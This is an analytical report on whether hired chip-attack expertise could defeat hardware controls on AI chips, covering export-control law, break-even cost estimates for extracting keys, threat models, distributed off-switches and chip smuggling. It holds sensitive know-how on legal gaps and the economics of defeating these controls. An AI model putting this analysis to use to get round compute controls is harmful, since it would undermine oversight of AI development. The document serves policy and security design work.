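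### Help from a person

An expert can help a foreign client without handing over a listed instrument or document, by choosing the target, correcting mistakes at the machine or telling a beginner when to stop. Governments have controls on this kind of help but designed them mainly for weapons, military intelligence and advanced chip production.

Section 744.6 of the US export regulations applies to "US persons", who include American companies and, wherever they live, American citizens and permanent residents. They need a licence to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes in many countries, even if they use only foreign equipment and their own skill. They also need one to support military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. "Support" includes taking a job or performing a service that the person knows may help such a programme or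 agency.

The rule also restricts Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes related end-use controls on the "development" and "production" of such chips and of the equipment to make them. Opening a finished processor to extract a key is neither, though opening one to help a factory copy the circuit might count as development.

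In July 2024 the Bureau proposed extending the rule to civilian intelligence services, but it had not done so when the administration changed in January 2025. Under the rule as it then stood, an American might not need a licence under section 744.6 to help such a service, but could still need one under the State Department's arms rules, which cover "defense services" to foreign governments.

The EU's equivalent is Article 8 of Regulation 2021/821. It defines technical assistance broadly, to include advice, training and passing on practical skills, and it can apply to help given to a foreign resident visiting the EU. But it covers only help with listed items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for certain military uses, mostly in countries under an arms embargo. Providers need permission if the authorities have warned them of such a use. If they already know of one, they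 must notify the authorities, who decide whether permission is required.

It is unclear whether Article 8's military rule applies to China, because the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by formal decision, while the EU's opposition to arms sales to China rests on a 1989 political declaration. Member states can also go further than the EU requires. A compilation by the European Commission (2026) includes a Flemish decree of December 2025 that regulates technical assistance as well as exports.

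### A Dutch laboratory with a foreign client

If a data-centre company outside the EU sent several AI processors to a Dutch laboratory and asked it to extract a key from them, EU export law would not require a licence for the work itself, because opening the chips in the Netherlands is not an export.

The laboratory would probably need a licence to send the client a detailed method or a specially built attack tool. The EU list follows the Wassenaar wording on cryptography, including the note on evaluation results. General licences cover many exports to close partners such as the United States and Japan, but they exclude equipment for defeating cryptography. Dutch law on strategic services may add requirements.

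The legal position is much less clear if the laboratory sends only the key. The key may be a result of evaluating a security feature, but it contains no know-how. This gap favours a client who wants a single result over one who wants to learn the method. Training the client's engineers would come under Article 8 only if the assistance related to a listed item and to one of the specified military uses, which do not include avoiding a commercial licence fee.

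American law may still apply because of the chips. Anyone, American or not, who knowingly uses or services goods exported in breach of US rules can break those rules too. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that even using certain Huawei AI processors could break them, because the processors had probably been made in breach of American controls. A Dutch laboratory that knew its samples were smuggled would take a serious legal risk, though a client might hide the smuggling from it with false purchase papers. Returning an intact processor to a restricted country could also require an American licence.

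### An American engineer abroad

No general rule requires an American chip evaluator to get a licence before taking a job with a data-centre company in the Gulf or in China, and the evaluator may use ordinary skills there, such as preparing samples. But taking a former employer's controlled design documents, or explaining their contents to new colleagues, would be an export.

Whether an engineer needs a licence can depend on the employer. Working for a Chinese military intelligence service would require one under section 744.6, and the Bureau would almost certainly refuse it. Work for a civilian company with no connection to weapons or chip production would usually fall outside that section. If the company secretly worked for military intelligence, an engineer who knew this would be breaking the law, but one who had been thoroughly deceived might not be.

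Building attack equipment carries more legal risk than using it. Under a note to entry 5E002 in the eCFR, technical assistance that draws on American technology may need a licence if it is meant to help develop or produce controlled encryption products, including equipment for defeating cryptography. A licence may be needed even if the algorithm is public or foreign. An engineer who designs a key-extraction bench in Dubai may therefore need permission that a colleague operating a rented ion beam does not. It is unclear how much of an engineer's experience counts as "American technology" after ten years of work in the United States.

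The engineer could apply for a licence or ask the Bureau for advice before leaving. A specialist from most other countries would face fewer legal questions, because few governments restrict their citizens' work abroad as broadly as the United States does.

### A client and laboratory in the same country

Export controls have the least effect when the client and the laboratory are in the same country and that country has no comparable ones, because they don't need to send a key, a method or a person across a border. If the laboratory already has its instruments and employs local staff, American and European officials may have nothing to license.

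American law could still apply because of the chips. Handing a controlled processor to a new user in the same country can count as an "in-country transfer" that requires a licence, and the rule against dealing in illegally exported goods also applies. But investigators would have to learn of the transfer and find someone they could punish, and a local company with no American business could ignore the risk.

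Foreign controls have more effect when the laboratory needs outside help. It may need to import a microscope that meets the seven conditions, get an instrument repaired or recruit an American. A state with a mature chip industry needs such help less often than one starting from scratch, so the controls are more useful against a wealthy newcomer than against China.

### Enforcement in related cases

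The best-known export-control cases involve hacking services and chip-design tools, not invasive attacks on chips. In Project Raven, the Justice Department brought criminal charges against three American managers over unlicensed defence services to the United Arab Emirates, and the State Department later reached administrative settlements with them. Their work required a licence even though much of what they supplied was expertise. The same legal theory could apply to an American who attacked chips for a foreign intelligence service, but it would be harder to apply to one who did so for a private data-centre company.

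Selling tools leaves more evidence than sharing knowledge. In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design hardware and software to a Chinese military university. The university was on the Entity List, and some of the sales went through an alias. Prosecutors had orders, deliveries and payments to examine, but an engineer who teaches a colleague to operate an ion beam may leave no such records.

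### The burden on defensive research

Security researchers object that controls on attack tools also hinder the people who find weaknesses so that manufacturers can fix them. Defenders use the same microscopes as attackers, share methods across borders and employ foreign specialists. The Bureau accepts part of this argument. JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* reports that the Bureau has acknowledged that losing access to foreign talent and academics would have drawbacks.

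An earlier dispute showed that poorly drafted controls can do damage. In 2013 Wassenaar added controls related to "intrusion software", and in 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a version so broad that researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company. The department withdrew it, and in 2017 Wassenaar exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from the relevant technology controls. Entry 5E002 has no such exemption, so a laboratory that finds a flaw in an AI chip and wants to warn a foreign manufacturer privately may have to check whether another exception applies.

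Supporters of controls can reply that publication remains unrestricted, that the microscope rule affects only a small class of machines, and that exporters can ship to many allied countries without an individual licence. This is a good answer for a university team that publishes its work, but it is less convincing for a small private laboratory with confidential results and clients on several continents, because it must pay lawyers to classify each report.

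Stricter controls on ion beams would increase the burden, because failure-analysis laboratories buy these instruments for ordinary industrial work, and a worldwide licence requirement would affect far more laboratories than attackers. A narrower rule could require a licence for attacking a governed AI chip on behalf of a foreign client without the maker's consent, while exempting private disclosure to the maker. This rule would close the gap in the Dutch case by covering the key as well as the method. It would not cover a client and laboratory in the same uncontrolled country.

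## Whether bought capability would defeat controls on AI chips

A rich client can buy much of the skill that an invasive attack needs, but this would not necessarily defeat the controls on AI chips. The attack would have to work on a leading-edge chip, success on one chip would have to carry over to many, and the attack would have to cost less than other ways of getting the same computing power. If the client could have done the work in its own laboratories, the controls might fail, but not because the skill was available to buy.

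Nobody has publicly shown that invasive attack skills work on a leading-edge AI chip. If they do, whether buying them would defeat the controls depends mostly on what the chips have in common.

### Shared secrets and unique keys

If the chips share a secret, the client pays for only one attack, however many chips it owns. It can afford to ruin dozens of chips in the process, and once it has the secret it no longer needs the laboratory.

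If each chip has its own key, the first successful attack leaves much less to work out for the next chip but saves few hours at the instrument, and the client has to pay for those hours on every chip.

How much unique keys protect a chip depends on what the client wants. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one device, whereas escaping a licensing rule might require modifying thousands or millions. Unique keys therefore do little for a company whose AI model sits on a single stolen server, but much more to stop a data-centre owner from running a whole building of chips without a licence.

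Unique keys also help only if the chips share nothing else important. Petrie and Aarne warn that firmware common to all the chips can become a shared secret, and that one disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it. A laboratory might also open one chip and find a design flaw that it could exploit in the rest without opening them. It would then do the expensive work only once, as with a shared key. This is probably the most serious weakness in the argument that unique keys make invasive attacks uneconomic.

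A chip that only checks licences does not need to hold a secret. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the licensing authority signs each licence with a private key kept off the chip, and the chip checks the signature with a public key. Someone who opened the chip and read everything in it still could not sign a licence. They would have to steal the private key from the authority, and an ion beam would not help them do that. Because the private key is a shared secret, the paper recommends that several parties guard it jointly and that different batches of chips accept different keys.

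A chip that reports its location needs a secret to prove which chip it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that secure unique identities for chips were one to three years away, and noted that ordinary serial numbers do not withstand a determined adversary.

A successful attack is also useful for only a limited time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI chips last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two years. If the manufacturer fixes known weaknesses in each new generation, attackers have to start over.

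### A break-even example

The attack costs in this example are invented, but the chip price is realistic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an Nvidia H100. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips inside China worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each.

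Suppose a company wants 10,000 working chips free of their controls. That number is plausible for serious AI development. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000. Suppose the company pays a laboratory $20 million to develop the attack. If the chips have separate keys, opening each one costs a further $30,000, and the process destroys one in five.

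| | Shared secret | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the attack | $20 million | $20 million |
| Opening the chips | Nothing further | $375 million for 12,500 chips |
| Chips destroyed | A few samples | 2,500, worth $75 million |
| Total | About $20 million | $470 million |
| Cost per working chip | About $2,000 | $47,000 |

The company can unlock its chips for about 7 percent of what they cost if they all share a secret. If each chip has its own key, the company would do better to spend $300 million on 10,000 chips without controls, if it can find them, than to attack the locked ones.

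The general formula for the cost per working chip is

D/N + (c + (1 − s)P)/s

where D is the development cost, N the number of working chips wanted, c the cost of opening one chip, s the share that survive and P the price of a chip. A shared secret removes everything after the first term.

The formula also shows that separate keys alone do not make an attack unprofitable. If the other figures stay the same, the attack becomes cheaper than buying uncontrolled chips once the cost of opening each one falls below $16,400. At $500 an hour for an ion beam and its operator, the middle of IOActive's range, that is about 33 hours of work, so a designer who wants to deter this company has to make each chip take at least that long to open. IOActive's estimate for the RP2350 was well under the threshold, but that attack did not leave a working chip.

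The company would run out of qualified staff before it ran out of money. At $500 an hour, $30,000 per chip buys 60 hours, so 12,500 chips would take 750,000 hours. To finish within a year, the company would need 375 instruments, each running for 2,000 hours, and someone qualified to operate each one. It could spread the work over several years, but by then many of the chips would be out of date.

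When chips share a secret key, the cost of extracting it can be spread across all of them. If extraction costs $20 million, a client with 200 chips would pay $100,000 per chip and would not bother. A broker could pay the same $20 million and sell the result to many owners, and across a million chips the cost would be $20 each. A manufacturer that uses a shared key therefore has to consider what the key is worth to all the owners of its chips, not just the richest.

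### What counts as success in the published threat models

The threat model in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes whom a design is meant to stop and what they can do. It separates commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states with their own failure-analysis laboratories. The paper accepts that attackers may be able to open a chip. For firms and non-state groups, breaking the control should cost more than complying with it. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find. International nuclear inspectors similarly look for signs of cheating but cannot physically prevent it.

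Petrie and Aarne set a similar standard, that the cost of getting round the controls should outweigh the benefit "for most actors in most circumstances". *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the same reasoning to protective enclosures. An enclosure that an expert can open may still deter people if opening it is expensive or might destroy the chip.

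*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* instead sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. Some will spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught, others will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and the most dangerous will spend a lot and do not mind being discovered. This distinction is useful because evidence of tampering deters only attackers who expect an inspection and would suffer from its result, such as a cloud company audited by its home government. It would hardly worry a smuggler.

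Secrecy also limits the size of an operation. Petrie and Aarne expect a company deceiving its regulator to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. They also expect it to tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. They acknowledge that larger deceptions happen, and cite the dozens of Volkswagen employees who helped the company cheat on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of people, and one that had openly abandoned it might use thousands.

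Researchers disagree about whether a state could attack large numbers of chips one at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, even for highly capable attackers, and treats weaknesses inserted during design or manufacture as a greater concern. Petrie and Aarne think a state might set up a systematic process for disabling the controls on many chips. Its feasibility would depend on the success rate, time, cost and available equipment.

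Neither side gives a cost per chip. In the break-even example, $470 million is a bad bargain for a company, but a major power that cannot get the chips any other way could afford it and would have more trouble finding 375 operators. Unprofitability is therefore a sound standard for firms but a weak one for governments, whose reasons for wanting the chips may have little to do with profit.

### Spreading the control across the chip

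Designers can make attackers spend more on each chip by making the control harder to remove. The proposal for distributed off-switches aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it accepts that attackers might defeat the control on a few. Each security block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. Every block would control a small but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work and stop that part when the block's allowance ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* argues that this reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who have to succeed only once.

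Some rough arithmetic, again with invented numbers, suggests why. Suppose an attacker had to alter 1,000 blocks and had a 99.9 percent chance of altering each one without damage. Only about 37 percent of the chips would survive. At ten minutes a block, each attempt would take 167 hours and cost about $83,000 in instrument time, far more than the chip is worth. This assumes that nobody finds a quicker way. A mistake in the design of one block would appear in every copy, so the proposal recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

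No one has built such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues, based on experience with smart cards and payment terminals, that 40,000 transistors probably do not leave enough room for protection against power analysis and injected faults. It says the main alternative, a supervising processor sealed in with the AI chip, has advantages because designers can concentrate their defences on a single boundary. But an attacker who gets through that boundary defeats the whole control.

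In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want this enclosure to resist even states. They are confident that some version is feasible, but admit that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest American rating for physical protection, and knew of no public attack on any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, and say the cost per device, which a break-even calculation depends on, is difficult to estimate. AI chips are also awkward to enclose because the enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip.

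The sceptics expect these controls to fail for simpler reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that controls built into AI chips will probably have unfixable flaws unless governments and manufacturers make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of insecure chips. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. If this view is right, a client would have little use for an invasive attack, because cheaper methods would work on the same chips.

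### Other ways to get computing power

A buyer doesn't have to unlock a governed chip if it can get an ungoverned one. In 2026 ungoverned chips were plentiful, even in China, where US law restricts their sale.

Estimates of how much restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China vary, but all are large. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes the total is more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. If that counts only the chips' rated power, it equals about 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million of the older H200s. The research institute Epoch AI reportedly put the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That range comes from a personal blog, A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026), so it deserves some caution, but it overlaps with the SemiAnalysis figure.

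Individual cases show how buyers get restricted chips. US prosecutors allege that a group diverted $510 million worth of servers to China and put substitute machines in their place to deceive auditors. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were still buying restricted chips openly in 2026. CNAS says a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars, and describes a case in which one such company in Malaysia obtained 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see and then shipped them to China. By comparison, a $20 million research project to unlock a chip looks hard to justify.

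Renting chips is another option. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. A location check would not stop this, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be, but a licence that depended on who was using them might. The customer also relies on a provider that could lose its supply, and GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list.

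Some buyers can apply for permission to buy restricted chips. American rules let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China case by case, with a 25 percent tariff, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese government generally discourages such purchases but made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

These alternatives explain why an attack would make little commercial sense today, but they may not last. They exist largely because the chips now in circulation have no controls worth breaking. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would displace the others in the most advanced AI development between 3.7 and 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on them. During that period the old chips would become less useful, and smugglers would increasingly have only chips with controls to sell.

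Higher prices would have a similar effect. The 74 servers that Taiwanese authorities say reached China in another case were worth roughly $40 million. If each held eight chips, as such servers commonly do, that is about $68,000 per chip, though some of the money paid for the rest of the server. At that price, the attack with separate keys would cost about $56,500 per working chip, making it narrowly worthwhile. Successful controls could therefore create the demand for invasive attacks that is missing now, by making uncontrolled chips scarce and expensive.

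### Who would need to buy

States with advanced chip industries have the least need for outside laboratories, because they already employ failure analysts and their own companies may make or maintain the instruments. China is the obvious example, and it has the strongest reason to attack American controls. Such a state might still hire foreigners for a particular skill, as the ASML engineers in Shenzhen suggest, but it could probably do without them if it were willing to wait. A ban on private sales would at most slow it down.

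A wealthy state with large data centres and no chip industry does not fit neatly into the three tiers of attacker, in which states have their own laboratories. It would have a government's budget and could protect its contractors from prosecution at home, but it would have to buy the skill, much as the United Arab Emirates did for hacking in Project Raven. It would also depend on foreign companies for its next generation of chips. If caught, it could lose far more than it gained, so an attack is more likely after a political break with the supplier than before one.

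Companies are also likely to need outside help, since a data-centre operator has no reason to employ people who take chips apart. It could found a laboratory, as NDS did for smart cards, but a company with a few thousand chips would struggle to recover the cost unless they all held the same secret. Most would find it cheaper to pay for the licence, sue the chipmaker or rent capacity elsewhere. A smuggling network may be a more worrying commercial buyer, because it could sell unlocked chips to many customers.

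### How much private supply matters

One argument that private supply matters little is that the most capable and motivated attackers have their own laboratories, and almost everyone else has cheaper options. If the controls are weak, software or fault attacks will defeat them. If the controls are strong and each chip has its own secrets, no private laboratory has enough people to open thousands of chips. On this view, private capability is decisive only when a chip is hard to attack by cheaper means but opening one makes it easy to exploit many. A competent manufacturer should be able to avoid that combination by never using secrets shared between chips.

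This is a strong argument against the idea that buyers could hire laboratories to unlock whole data centres, but it is less convincing against the idea that they could open a first chip. Opening one chip takes a small team, which a rich client can assemble, and manufacturers do make mistakes, as Raspberry Pi did in trusting the RP2350's memory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that existing protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips, so the first generation of governed chips could well contain a flaw that affects all of them.

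The argument that private supply matters a great deal depends on that possibility. If such a flaw exists, the number of organisations able to find it determines how long the controls last. State laboratories might keep the flaw secret, because it is useful to them only while the manufacturer doesn't know about it. A private laboratory or broker could sell it to several clients, including smaller states and companies that could never have found it themselves. But the same private laboratories could also find the flaw for the manufacturer before the chips went on sale, so restricting their work indiscriminately might weaken the controls.
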